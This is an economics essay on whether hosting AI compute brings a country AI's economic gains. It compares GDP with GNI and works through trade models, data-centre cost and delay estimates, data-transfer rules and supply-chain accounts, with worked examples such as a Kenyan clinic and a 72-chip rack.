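# Does the Physical Location of Compute Determine Where AI's Economic Gains Accrue?

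## What counts as a gain from AI, and where it can land

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips, most of which companies keep in data centres that can be thousands of kilometres from the systems' users. Compute is the processing capacity these chips supply. Countries compete to host it, and the World Bank's *Data as a Commodity*, a blog post on the cloud business, lists the hoped-for benefits as jobs, a more modern economy and closer ties to the global digital industry. Compute also comes up in debates about benefit sharing, which *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. The routes it discusses include sharing computing power, widening access to AI systems and handing over part of the money that AI earns.

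It is unclear how much of that money stays where the machines are, because the owner of the chips, the owner of the model and the user are often in different countries.

A payment of a few cents for AI can involve five countries. For example, a clinic in Kenya might pay a US company for a chatbot that checks its staff's diagnoses. The chatbot runs on servers in a third country, using chips that another US company designed and a Taiwanese company made, and the chatbot company records its profit in Ireland.

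*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Staff who had a tool built on GPT-4o, a model from the US company OpenAI, wrote better notes and chose more appropriate treatment plans than colleagues without it. Their patients did not do measurably better, and treatment failed within 14 days for about 2% of patients in both groups. The model cost four US cents a patient, excluding the software and support around it, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents a patient lower with the tool. The researchers added the antibiotic analysis after the fact, but if the saving is real, it is nearly four times the cost of the model.

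### From chip design to the clinic

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) sort the industry into three overlapping groups. One group, hardware vendors, designs, makes and assembles the machines. Large US companies such as Nvidia do most of the chip design, Asian companies such as TSMC in Taiwan do most of the manufacturing, and much of the server assembly happens in Asia and Mexico.

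Cloud providers buy servers, put them in data centres and rent out the capacity, often by the GPU-hour (one AI chip for one hour). The biggest (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) are called hyperscalers and own data centres around the world. AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop models and sell access to them by subscription or by the amount of text a customer sends and receives. Google is both a hyperscaler and a lab. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their compute from others.

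A lab needs compute for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Users wait only for inference, for example when a clinical officer has a patient in the room. The *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), the companion to a World Bank trade model, accordingly treats training as a service that any country can sell to any other and assigns a cost to delay in inference. If location matters to the user, it should matter more for inference.

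### Kinds of gain

Money and other benefits come out of this chain in several forms, and the forms behave differently when somebody moves the machines.

| Gain | In the clinic example | What it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Technicians and guards at the data centre; researchers at the lab | The place where each person works |
| Tax revenue | Property and payroll tax on the data centre; tax on company profit | The site for property and payroll tax; for profit tax, largely the country where the company records the profit |
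| Payments for land and power | The lease and the electricity bill | The site |
| Profit and economic rent | Returns to shareholders of the lab, the hyperscaler and the chip companies | The owner |
| Spillovers | An engineer leaves the data centre and starts a local firm | The neighbourhood, if skilled work goes on there |
| Higher productivity | Clinic staff write better notes in about the same time | The user |
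| Consumer surplus | A person gets more from a free chatbot than they pay for it | The user |

Economic rent is income above the amount needed to keep a resource in its present use, and it lasts only as long as the resource is scarce or protected. For a company that hires out chips, it is the part of the hire fees left after covering the chips, the building, the electricity and a normal return on the company's money.

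Recent prices suggest that chip owners have been earning economic rent, at least while capacity is short. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including the building and cooling, and around $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud companies quote between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent one, so at those prices a fully rented rack pays for itself within about a year. Big customers negotiate their own prices, so the true return may be lower than the quoted one. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) instead attributes the rent to the model, which doesn't fit recent prices but may well be how things settle. It argues that anyone can hire broadly similar chips, so competition pushes down the return on hardware, whereas a trained model and its brand are hard to copy, so their owner can charge a markup.

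The labs' rent is still mostly hoped for. Wossnig concedes that OpenAI reportedly spends well over a dollar for each dollar of revenue and that the leading labs do not expect steady profits until about 2029 or 2030. The dispute matters less for location than it might seem, because both kinds of rent go to owners, who can live anywhere.

Users' gains are harder to see than company profits and may be larger. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used samples of a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They matched each conversation to a work task, estimated the hours saved, and valued those hours at wages in the user's country. Scaling up to the whole chatbot market, they valued the time saved at about $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of the combined GDP of 86 countries. The scaling is very uncertain, and other assumptions give totals from $1.6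 trillion to $6.1 trillion. Fan and Nguyen call the figure the labour cost of the time saved. It doesn't measure extra output or show whether workers or employers keep the gain.

Consumer surplus is the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) measured it for chatbots by asking US users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The answers imply an average of $124.50 a month. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, that comes to $172 billion a year. Consumers worldwide paid the main chatbot companies about $14.2 billion in 2025.

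The mean is the right figure for calculating a total, but here it depends heavily on how a minority of enthusiasts answered a hypothetical question. The median user would take about $11, and multiplying that by the same number of users would give only $16 billion. By July 2026 the estimate had reached $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the running update to the study. Nearly half of the people in the March survey used chatbots for work, so some of this surplus is probably the same benefit that Fan and Nguyen count as time saved, and adding the two totals would be a mistake.

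### Why GDP alone misleads

GDP is the income produced inside a country. Gross national income (GNI) is the income its residents receive, after payments to and from foreigners. The two are close in many countries, but a foreign-owned data centre adds more to the host country's GDP than to its GNI.

Suppose a foreign company builds a data centre in a small country and sells $100 million of computing a year to customers abroad. It pays $15 million to local electricity and maintenance firms and $5 million for imported parts. Its value added, which is sales minus what it pays other businesses for inputs, is $80 million. From that, it pays $4 million in wages and $6 million in local taxes, and the owner keeps $70 million. If the local suppliers import nothing themselves, the country's GDP rises by $95 million, the data centre's $80 million plus the suppliers' $15 million. Residents get $25 million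 of that through wages, taxes and the suppliers' income.

GNI is a much better measure than GDP of what a host country gains from a data centre, but it still overstates the gain. In this example GNI rises by $65 million, while residents receive $25 million. AI chips go out of date quickly (Wossnig gives the leading ones two to three years), so a good part of the owner's $70 million only replaces ageing equipment. If that part is $40 million, the remaining $30 million is profit. National accountants subtract the $30 million as income paid abroad but leave in the $40 million. Subtracting that as well gives net national income, which rises by the residents' $25 million.

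Ireland has this problem on a national scale. Its Central Statistics Office (CSO) publishes a modified GNI that removes some of the distortions. For 2025, the CSO's *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results* gives a GDP of €602 billion, a GNI of €430 billion and a modified GNI of €334 billion, about 55% of GDP. The largest deduction from GNI to modified GNI is €69 billion of depreciation on imported research services and intellectual property, the same kind of item as the $40 million of worn-out chips. The CSO (2026) also estimates that GDP grew by 8.0% in 2025, while gross national product, a measure similar to GNI that excludes the multinationals' profits, grew by 1.0%. These figures cover every multinational in Ireland, and most of the gap has nothing to do with AI, but the accounting would work the same way for a country full of foreign-owned servers.

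For users, GDP instead understates the gains from AI. It counts what people pay, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to it, however much its users value it. A country that hosts servers for foreigners can therefore appear to gain a lot from AI, while one whose people use AI heavily can appear to gain little.

### Four candidate answers

The simplest view is that gains go where the chips are. Spending on wages, leases and electricity supports this view, but the best argument for it is about control. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI usage, argues that host countries have priority access to the chips on their soil, legal authority over them and the power to set the tax on them, while other countries have to rent.

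Gains land in different places when they are traced by ownership. Wossnig points out that a British or European customer of a lab such as OpenAI signs a contract with the lab's Irish subsidiary or its US parent, so the payment crosses the border as a fee. In Wossnig's simulation, raising the share of AI compute located in the country from 20% to 100% gives the country more hardware income to tax but doesn't change the rent on the model. The simulation assumes this result, so it isn't evidence for the ownership view, but it is exactly what holders of that view believe.

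Countries that use AI can also gain from it. In the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit, since small, cheap tools can improve medical care, schooling and farm advice. A country may gain a little even without using AI much. In simulations in the OECD working paper *AI meets trade*, countries that are slow to adopt AI still benefit from cheaper imports, but they need to adopt it at home to keep their own industries competitive.

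The last candidate is talent and data. Carpinelli and colleagues count skilled staff and compute among the labs' largest costs, and salaries go to the places where staff live. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes how top researchers cluster in a few places, above all in the United States, where companies offer pay and resources that employers in poorer countries can't match. Knowledge seems to travel with them. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) tracks AI workers as they change jobs and finds that companies at the centre of these moves later had higher market values than companies with similar numbers of AI staff. This is a correlation between firms, not direct evidence about countries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that importing AI tools is not enough, because the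 tools have to suit local languages and institutions, which takes local data.

### Moving the chips

These answers overlap, and most data centres involve a bit of each. To separate them, it helps to imagine moving the same chips to another country, with the same owners and users, and to ask which incomes would move with them.

In the clinic example, suppose the hyperscaler closes its site in the third country and opens an identical one outside Nairobi. The technicians' wages, the lease, the electricity bill and the property tax are now paid in Kenya, and Kenya's GDP goes up. The lab's markup, the hyperscaler's profit and the chip designer's margin go to the same shareholders as before. The clinic's staff write the same notes with the same help. Profit tax might move, by an amount that depends on tax law and on the prices the hyperscaler's subsidiaries charge one another. Spillovers might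 move too, if the new site's employees learn something they can use elsewhere.

When income moves to a new host country, the host gains only the amount by which its land, power and workers earn more than they otherwise would have, plus any tax it would not otherwise have collected. If the data centre buys electricity that a Kenyan factory would have bought at the same price, that sale does not make Kenya richer.

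Because the test keeps the users fixed, it also misses any gains from new users that local servers might bring in. Local servers might attract users because responses come faster or because a government trusts a system that nobody abroad can switch off. Only evidence on what users did after the servers arrived can show whether this happens.

Location *determines* where a gain lands if the gain goes wherever the chips go, regardless of who owns or uses them. The data centre's electricity bill is an example. Location *contributes* if moving the chips shifts part of a gain and other factors settle the rest, as is probably the case for profit tax. A *precondition* is something a gain requires but that does not guarantee it. Compute somewhere in the world is a precondition for every gain in the table, but it doesn't follow that compute at home is one. Electricity and an internet connection at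 the user's end plainly are preconditions. The World Bank reports that nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access. A new data centre in a country's capital would not by itself change either.

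## Trade models: what a country can earn by hosting compute

*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) uses a trade model to test whether energy-rich developing countries could export compute. By Lokshin's estimates most of them can't, for reasons that have little to do with electricity. Compute looks like a possible export because countries with cheap hydropower have long sold some of it abroad as aluminium. Smelters use so much electricity that it pays to build them near the dam. Data centres also use a lot of electricity, and sending an answer down a cable is far easier than shipping metal.

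Investors already behave as the model predicts. Of the 85 countries in the model, Kyrgyzstan could produce compute most cheaply, but it has only 5 megawatts (MW) of data centres, a twentieth of the capacity of one large modern site, and almost no foreign investment in the industry. The developing countries that attract the most investment (Malaysia, India and Brazil) rank in the middle on cost.

### From cheap power to a delivered price

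The model is Ricardian, meaning that countries differ in how cheaply they can produce something, and buyers go to the cheapest source once they have counted the cost of delivery. It starts from the cost of producing a unit of compute, which in simplified form is:

*cost = (electricity price × electricity used) + hardware + building*

The electricity used includes cooling, so it is higher in hot countries. The hardware term is the price of the chip spread over its working hours, and the building term does the same for the data centre. Lokshin replaces subsidised electricity prices with prices that cover the cost of supply, because some countries look cheap only while the state pays part of the bill. A government that sells subsidised power to a foreign data centre also subsidises that data centre's customers.

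Two further costs stand between the producer and the buyer:

*delivered price = cost × (1 + latency cost) × (1 + trust premium)*

Lokshin models latency, the delay between a request and its answer, as an "iceberg" cost from trade theory, in which part of the cargo melts on the way and the seller has to send more than arrives. The model uses measured delays between pairs of countries and applies the cost only to inference.

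The trust premium, which Lokshin calls a sovereignty premium, is the extra cost a buyer attaches to putting data and computing under another country's jurisdiction. It depends on both the buyer's country and the host's, so a host that one buyer avoids may suit another. *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub* (bne IntelliNews) describes Siberian data centres whose biggest customer is China. Power costs 4.5 to 6.5 cents a kilowatt-hour in the special economic zones of Russia's Far East, and two to two and a half times as much in eastern China. A European bank would probably not send its records to Russia, whatever discount cheap power made possible.

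Finally, no country can sell more GPU-hours than its grid can power. Lokshin caps each country's sales based on its electricity consumption, so the cheapest producer can't supply the whole world and buyers move on to the next cheapest. In any market with such caps, the price has to cover the costs of the most expensive producer that buyers need, and cheaper producers keep the difference between that price and their own costs. Any rent a host earns from cheap power would come from this difference.

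Production costs in the model differ by only 12 to 20% between countries, because hardware makes up about 90% of the unit cost and chips cost much the same everywhere. A country whose power and buildings cost three times as much as another's therefore has total costs only about a fifth higher (90 + 30 against 90 + 10). Once Lokshin adds the trust premium, the low-cost developing countries lose nearly all the exports they might have sold to buyers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

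Developing-country operators can also face higher financing costs. One that borrows at home can have a cost of capital ten percentage points higher than a hyperscaler's, which adds about 29 cents to each GPU-hour. That is roughly four times the difference in electricity cost among the twenty cheapest producers. The 29-cent figure looks about right. Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of a 72-chip rack at $4.5 million, or about $62,500 per installed chip. If the owner pays off the loan evenly, the average balance is half that amount, and ten extra points of interest on it come to about 36 cents an hour.

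The trust premium is harder to check because distrust has no published price. Lokshin's data include published scores for the rule of law and regulatory quality, and a grid-reliability index that rests partly on Lokshin's own scoring. Kyrgyzstan's lack of investment is consistent with a trust premium, but a small home market or a slow grid connection would have the same effect. Distrust also does not always prevent investment, since Lokshin lists a $4 billion project in Armenia with 50,000 GPUs.

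### When a small premium cancels nearly free power

Suppose a GPU-hour costs $2.00 to produce in the buyer's own country. Of that, $1.80 is hardware, 12 cents is electricity (1.5 kilowatt-hours at 8 cents each) and 8 cents is the building. In a host country with the same hardware and building costs but power at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 1.5 cents and the GPU-hour costs just under $1.90, about 5% less.

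If legal advice, insurance and back-up arrangements add 6% to the cost of using a foreign GPU-hour, the total is $2.01 and the buyer chooses domestic compute. Even if the host gave its electricity away, a premium of about 6.4% would cancel its price advantage.

If the foreign operator also borrows locally at an interest rate ten percentage points higher, its cost rises by 29 cents. Even free electricity could not make up for that, because the buyer's whole electricity bill at home was 12 cents.

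### What a year's delay costs

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) approaches the same problem from the investor's side. Its financial model, built at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, values a 100 MW data centre owned by a hyperscaler in each of ten countries. The model adds up the money coming in and going out over twelve years, plus a resale value, and discounts later sums at 6% a year. The result for the United States is about $10 billion. The paper then changes one factor at a time.

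| Change to the US data centre | Value lost |
|---|---|
| It opens a year late | $543 million |
| The electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| It loses typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| It opens three months late | $178 million |
| Servers face moderate tariffs | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because a site of this size brings in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. Most of the waiting is for electricity. The estimated time from approval to first operation is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The UAE and the United States rank highest, and Germany ranks last. Some of these timings are based on little evidence. The figure for India's grid, for example, comes mainly from two projects. The baseline also excludes the war with Iran, and a prolonged war would drop the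 UAE to sixth.

Both models find that location, including its electricity prices, has little effect on costs because chips cost the same everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put power below 5% of revenue in their US baseline. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, from the research organisation GovAI, found that the total cost of a 100 MW site was similar in the UAE and the United States, though the comparison left out the time needed to connect to the grid.

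McKinsey's *Colocation data centers*, in which energy accounts for much of the cost gap between countries, is an apparent exception. A colocation company rents out buildings, power and cooling, and its tenants typically bring their own chips, so electricity is a larger share of its costs than if it also bought the chips. A local firm that owns only the building should therefore care much more about the power price than its tenants do.

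The main obstacle is delay in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model and distrust in Lokshin's, and much of this difference comes from what each model holds fixed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that compute sells for the same price in every country, so a trust discount can't appear in their results. They also give every site a big technology company's cost of capital, which removes the financing gap. Of their ten countries, only the UAE and India are not rich democracies. Lokshin's main results leave out the cost of delay.

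Their own figures suggest that the selling price matters more than anything in the table. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to the value of the site, or some $850 million. Free electricity would add about $441 million, if the site's value changes in proportion to the electricity price. A cut of around 2.6% in the selling price would then cancel the gain from free electricity, an even smaller margin than in the $2.00 example. When they checked actual cloud prices, most of the countries fell within a 10% band, but South Korea was 23% higher. The UAE's lead over the United States is only 3.5% of the site's value, so modest differences in what customers will pay could change the ranking.

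The most likely way for a developing country to overcome both distrust and expensive finance is to let a hyperscaler build the data centers. The hyperscaler brings its reputation and cheap capital, but keeps the profit.

### Why the profit stays with the owner

Trade theory has a standard way to describe this. Rogers and Martin (1995), in *Industrial location and public infrastructure*, studied how public infrastructure affects where firms settle, and economists have since used their set-up for many questions about capital that moves. Machines can go to any country, but the people who own them stay put and spend the income at home. Leaving out tax and land, the incomes are:

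*GDP = wages + return on the capital located in the country*

*GNI = wages + return on the capital its residents own*

Moving servers therefore shifts GDP from the old host to the new one, but neither country's GNI changes unless wages do. In models of this kind, the only other gain for the new host's residents is that they avoid transport costs on goods made nearby, which for compute means they get faster responses.

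A 100 MW site running at full capacity uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 5 cents each, the host's power company takes in about $44 million, under 2% of what Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect such a site to earn in a year at its initial prices. If the country could have exported the same power at 4 cents, hosting leaves it about $9 million better off. If the power comes from a dam that would otherwise have spilled the water unused, nearly all of the $44 million is a gain. The case for hosting is therefore strongest when a country has cheap power with no other buyer.

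Rogers and Martin also found that firms move into a poor country when its government improves domestic infrastructure, but leave when it improves links with the outside world, because they can then serve the poor market from a better location. A new subsea cable could therefore attract data centres or drive them away. It would let local data centres sell abroad, but it would also help a data centre in Frankfurt serve the country's own users.

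### The pull of large markets

Cost differences this small leave room for other forces, such as demand. *Scale Economies, Product Differentiation, and the Pattern of Trade* (Krugman 1980) shows why production gathers where the customers are. Suppose each plant has a large fixed cost, shipping costs money, and one country has twice as many customers as another. A firm then saves most by building in the larger country and shipping to the smaller. Enough firms do this that the larger country ends up with a bigger share of production than of customers, and exports the surplus.

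Data centres have fixed costs too, such as network links, specialist staff and spare capacity. The World Bank's *Compute* reports that in 2024 the United States hosted half of the world's secure internet servers and other high-income countries another 41%. Krugman's reasoning predicts this pattern, although where the big cloud companies are based and the early spread of the internet would also explain it.

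Krugman's later work on geography adds a feedback loop, in which workers who move to a growing region spend their wages there, which attracts more firms. The background paper for the 2008 Nobel Prize traces this work to the last section of his 1979 article, which argued that the same framework could explain migration. Foreign-owned servers create little of this feedback. Lokshin describes compute exports as intensive in capital and energy rather than labour, and the servers' owners spend their income elsewhere.

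Being close to customers can matter more than economies of scale. Brainard (1997), which Lokshin cites, studies the choice between one big plant that exports and several smaller plants near customers. US multinationals in the data produced more abroad, relative to exporting, where transport costs and trade barriers were high and where large plants had little advantage over small ones. Training seems to favor one big site. Inference could go either way, depending on how much users mind a delay.

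Users often won't mind much if the compute is far away. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a request that crosses 10,000 kilometres and back takes about a tenth of a second in transit. That delay matters for live speech or trading, but a chatbot can take several seconds to write a long answer.

### When the host does earn a rent

GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers* raises the worry that small hosts will become mere landlords of the machines. Being a landlord is a good business when the property is scarce, but most hosts offer land and power similar to what a company can find in many other places.

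Grid connections are scarce, which favours countries with power ready to use. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a large data centre takes one or two years to build, while a new transmission line takes four to eight. It reports waits of five to seven years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia, which has about 13% of the world's data-centre capacity. In its simulations, companies build new sites where energy is plentiful and send the work there by fibre. This brings more than 95% of the delayed capacity online in 2030, mostly in Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula.

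Qu and colleagues also find that construction costs fall by 44 to 47%. This can be consistent with a 12 to 20% spread in total costs because their construction costs cover the building, cooling, power equipment and land, but not the chips. If those items are about a fifth of the investment, as in an estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, a 45% saving on them cuts the total by around 9%. Qu and colleagues also exclude regions where investors might not get their money back, and they don't charge buyers a trust premium. Even so, the places that come out ahead are mostly rich.

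If a year's delay in connecting a site costs the investor $543 million, the investor would pay at most about that much to avoid it. Spread over twelve years at 6%, that comes to about $65 million a year, or a premium of about 7 cents on each kilowatt-hour the site uses. The host can charge this much only if its rivals are a full year slower. If several countries can connect a site equally fast, competition between them will push the premium down, and it will disappear once the connection queues clear.

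Who within the country gets the money depends on who controls the grid connection. If the utility must serve applicants in order at a fixed tariff, the data-centre owner keeps most of the benefit, since it pays the ordinary price for something worth far more. A developer who joined the queue early can sell a connected site at a markup. The government gets the rent if it auctions connections or attaches conditions to a faster permit. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour fast lanes for projects that pay for new power plants or make tax commitments. They also cite an industry claim that two-thirds of data-centre power requests disappear when developers have to pay, which suggests that many applicants are holding a place in the queue without planning to build. A host that grants a long tax holiday, as India has, may be giving its rent back.

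A new data centre can leave other electricity users worse off. If it pushes up the price of power, households and factories pay more, and much of the generators' gain comes from them. In *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, Aykut, Jung and colleagues (2026) therefore call on governments to plan digital expansion together with energy and grid investment.

When a service needs a quick response, a distant data centre is a poor substitute for a local one, so owners of well-connected sites near users can charge more. McKinsey attributes continued investment in expensive markets like the United Kingdom to their fibre connections and closeness to major users. This rent goes to landowners, network companies and builders around big cities. It does little for a remote country with cheap power, the kind Lokshin set out to study.

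**Data-transfer restrictions.** A government can also create scarcity by legally restricting the transfer of data abroad. In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) tracked data-centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. During that period, 71 of these countries had rules on sending personal data abroad that were at least as strict as those in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The study compared countries before and after they adopted such rules with countries that had not yet adopted them.

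Across all the countries, the laws' estimated effect on data centre openings was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In countries whose industries sell mostly to final consumers, and so presumably handle more personal data, about 1.3 more data centres opened each year, an increase of a third. There was no measurable change in countries with below-median GDP. Cryptocurrency-mining sites, which these laws don't apply to, showed no response, so a general push for data centres is unlikely to explain the increase. The study counts sites of every kind and size, so it provides little evidence about AI data centres.

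Even where the law does bring in servers, local customers pay for them. Firms that would have used cheaper computing abroad must buy at home, and in Kässi and Lehdonvirta's model total use of compute can fall while the number of local data centres rises. The rent is then a transfer from local users to data-centre owners. If the owners are foreign, the country as a whole may be worse off, although it may still want the law for privacy or security. A poor country could end up with the compliance costs and no new servers.

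### Losing exports to AI

A country's income from hosting compute has to be weighed against what AI may do to its other exports. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn that AI could undo some of the gains developing countries have made from joining the world economy. Many of these countries grew by exporting labour-intensive goods and services. If AI saves labour, foreign buyers need less of what they sell. If it also saves natural resources, exporters of raw materials face the same problem. A few firms, mostly in rich countries, may also come to dominate the AI market and collect high profits from everyone else. Poorer countries' terms of trade would then worsen, meaning that their exports would buy fewer imports.

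Suppose a call centre in the Philippines charges a US company $10 an hour, and an AI system can do the same work for $2. The US company saves $8, and the $2 goes to the AI lab and the companies that supply its compute. The Philippines loses $10 of export income, less whatever the workers can earn in other jobs. If the servers are in Manila and electricity is 5% of the $2, the country gets back 10 cents, before counting the cost of generating the power.

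Lokshin presents compute exports as a possible way into the AI economy for countries that Korinek and Stiglitz fear will be left behind. But compute exports suit countries with spare energy and few frictions with buyers, while labour-saving AI most threatens countries that sell labour. Even in the countries that fit both descriptions, there is no reason to expect the gains from compute exports to match the losses from labour-saving AI.

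This argument implies losses but doesn't establish how large they will be. Cheaper AI-produced imports have the opposite effect, as the simulations in *AI meets trade* showed for slow adopters. That study covers only OECD and G20 economies, though, which leaves out most of the countries Korinek and Stiglitz worry about.

### What the models leave out

In a Ricardian model, buyers choose the cheapest seller and prices stay close to costs, but rental prices for AI chips have lately been far above costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that when profits are high enough, all costs matter less and companies build where they can get a lot of power quickly. If the shortage of compute ends, the small cost differences in Lokshin's model should start to matter again.

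Electricity may matter more once the chips are in place, because their price is then a sunk cost and power is one of the few costs an owner can still avoid. *Position* argues that local electricity prices shape the cost of producing each extra unit of AI output. It cites industrial power prices that differ two- to threefold between major regions, though it treats its pricing evidence as suggestive. In a glut of compute, owners would switch off the sites with expensive power first. A country with cheap power might therefore struggle to attract a data centre but keep it longer than other hosts would.

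The assumption that everyone pays the same for hardware fails where governments restrict chip sales. McKinsey notes that less advanced chips, which are common in China because of export controls, use more energy per unit of computing. That makes cheap electricity more valuable to countries that can't buy the best chips. Neither model covers what happens if a foreign government cuts off a host country that already has the best chips.

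Both models are also mainly about where companies will build and sell. They are of little use for judging whether a data centre trains local engineers or pushes up local rents, which only studies of host regions can measure. They also treat a country's reputation as fixed, although hosting might change it. A country that honours its power contracts and does not interfere with its first foreign data centre for ten years may face a smaller trust premium on the second.

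## Supply-chain accounts: who earns each dollar spent on AI

Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of a GPU-hour in Lokshin's trade model, so a country that supplies the site and the electricity gets only a small part of what the customer pays. Economists trace the rest with supply-chain accounts, which divide the price of a finished product among the companies and countries that worked on it, according to the value each added.

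Jason Dedrick, Kenneth Kraemer and Greg Linden traced who earned the money from each sale of Apple's iPod in the late 2000s, and later did the same for the iPhone. Apple kept the largest share of the iPod's price. Assembly in China earned a few dollars per device, even though trade statistics counted almost the whole factory price as a Chinese export.

Spending on AI is harder to trace to the companies that earn it than spending on an iPod, because many of those companies sell other things too and don't report AI separately. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, therefore started from the US national accounts.

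### How much of the boom the United States keeps

Statisticians can measure GDP as consumption plus investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. When a US company buys a $3 million server from a factory in Mexico, investment and imports each rise by $3 million, so US GDP does not change. Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted the related technology imports from US investment in information equipment and software, a category wider than AI.

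In the first quarter of 2025, technology investment grew at an annual rate of 36% and seemed to add more than 1 percentage point to US growth. Net of imports, it added about 0.3 points that quarter, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Over the nine months, it accounted for around 20% of growth, which is still a lot for spending worth about 4% of GDP. Evercore ISI, an investment research firm, got similar results for the first half of the year and calculated that the share would have been 70% without subtracting imports. Server imports almost doubled from the year before, and most came from Mexico and Vietnam.

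Subtracting the full price of imported servers probably removes too much, because part of that price pays for American work. Suppose Nvidia receives $2 million of the price of a $3 million server. At its current gross margin of about 75%, it keeps about $1.5 million after paying to have the chips made, and uses it to pay its engineers and shareholders. If a Mexican plant assembles the server and ships it to Texas, trade figures record a $3 million import. Nvidia's $1.5 million is then left out of US GDP unless statisticians also record it as a US export, and Carpinelli and colleagues warn that some of it may go unrecorded.

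Summing value added by industry avoids part of this problem and also counts sales of computing services from data centres already running. On this measure, technology industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, about 40% of growth in the half-year. But these industries do much besides AI, so the figure overstates AI's contribution.

If Google serves a French customer from Frankfurt instead of Virginia, the sale counts towards German GDP and the profit should still count towards US GNI. In practice, the profit may not appear in either figure, because transfer prices, which one part of a company charges another, can shift it to other countries, including low-tax ones. Carpinelli and colleagues report that roughly half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States, while the largest cloud companies outside China are all American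 and build worldwide. They warn that it is unclear how the location of data centres relates to the revenue and profit that these companies report.

### One rack, three kinds of ownership

The 72-chip rack in the Bank of Italy paper costs $4.5 million to install, including $3 million for the server. It costs $190,000 a year to run, including $105,000 for electricity, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year.

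The calculation below adds five assumptions of its own:

- Customers rent the rack all year round.
- Everything wears out evenly over four years, at about $1.1 million a year, and is then worth nothing.
- All the running costs go to local firms that import nothing.
- The host collects no tax on the owner's profit.
- In the case with a local loan, banks in the host country lend the foreign owner the full $4.5 million at 8%. The owner repays it in four equal yearly instalments, so the interest averages $225,000 a year.

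The table shows how much one rack adds to the host country's accounts, in millions of dollars a year.

| Yearly rent | GDP | GNI, owned at home | GNI, owned abroad | GNI, owned abroad with a local loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1 (highest quote) | 10.1 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 6.6 (lowest quote) | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 3.3 (half the lowest quote) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 (owner breaks even after interest) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

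Each GNI figure includes the $1.1 million that only replaces worn-out equipment. After subtracting it, residents' income at the lowest quoted rent is $5.5 million if a resident owns the rack, $0.2 million if a foreigner owns it, and $0.4 million if a foreigner owns it and borrows the money locally. GDP is $6.6 million in all three cases.

When a foreigner owns the rack, the rent doesn't affect the income of the host's residents. If lower rent cut the rack's contribution to the host's GDP from $10.1 million to $1.5 million, residents would still earn the same $190,000 from electricity, maintenance and the like, less whatever the power would have earned elsewhere.

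Ownership matters less as rents fall, but rents would have to fall by more than three-quarters from the lowest quote before the owner only broke even. The break-even rent is about $1.5 million a year, or $2.44 per GPU-hour. Without interest it is $2.08, close to the $2.00 in the earlier electricity example. At the break-even rent, a domestic owner earns no more than a lender would, so residents receive the same $0.4 million whether they own the rack or finance it. Below that rent the owner loses money, but if the owner is foreign, residents don't bear the loss and local suppliers are still paid until the owner switches the machines off.

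The local loan is a poor deal for the host because its banks share the owner's losses but not the profit. The loan brings in at most $0.9 million of interest over four years, and the banks could have earned some of that on other loans. If rents collapse after the first year and the owner defaults, the banks are still owed $3.4 million, with a rack of used chips as security.

If local firms supply everything except the server and the land, construction adds about $1.4 million to GDP that year, almost twice the $760,000 that local suppliers earn over the next four years of running the rack. If the country also imports the electrical and cooling equipment, construction adds only around $0.5 million. The building will outlast the chips, so the next rack installed there will add less.

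The tax assumption matters most. At the lowest quoted rent, the foreign owner makes a profit of about $5.3 million a year. If the owner recorded all of that profit in the host country, a 15% tax would raise $0.8 million, about four times what local suppliers receive.

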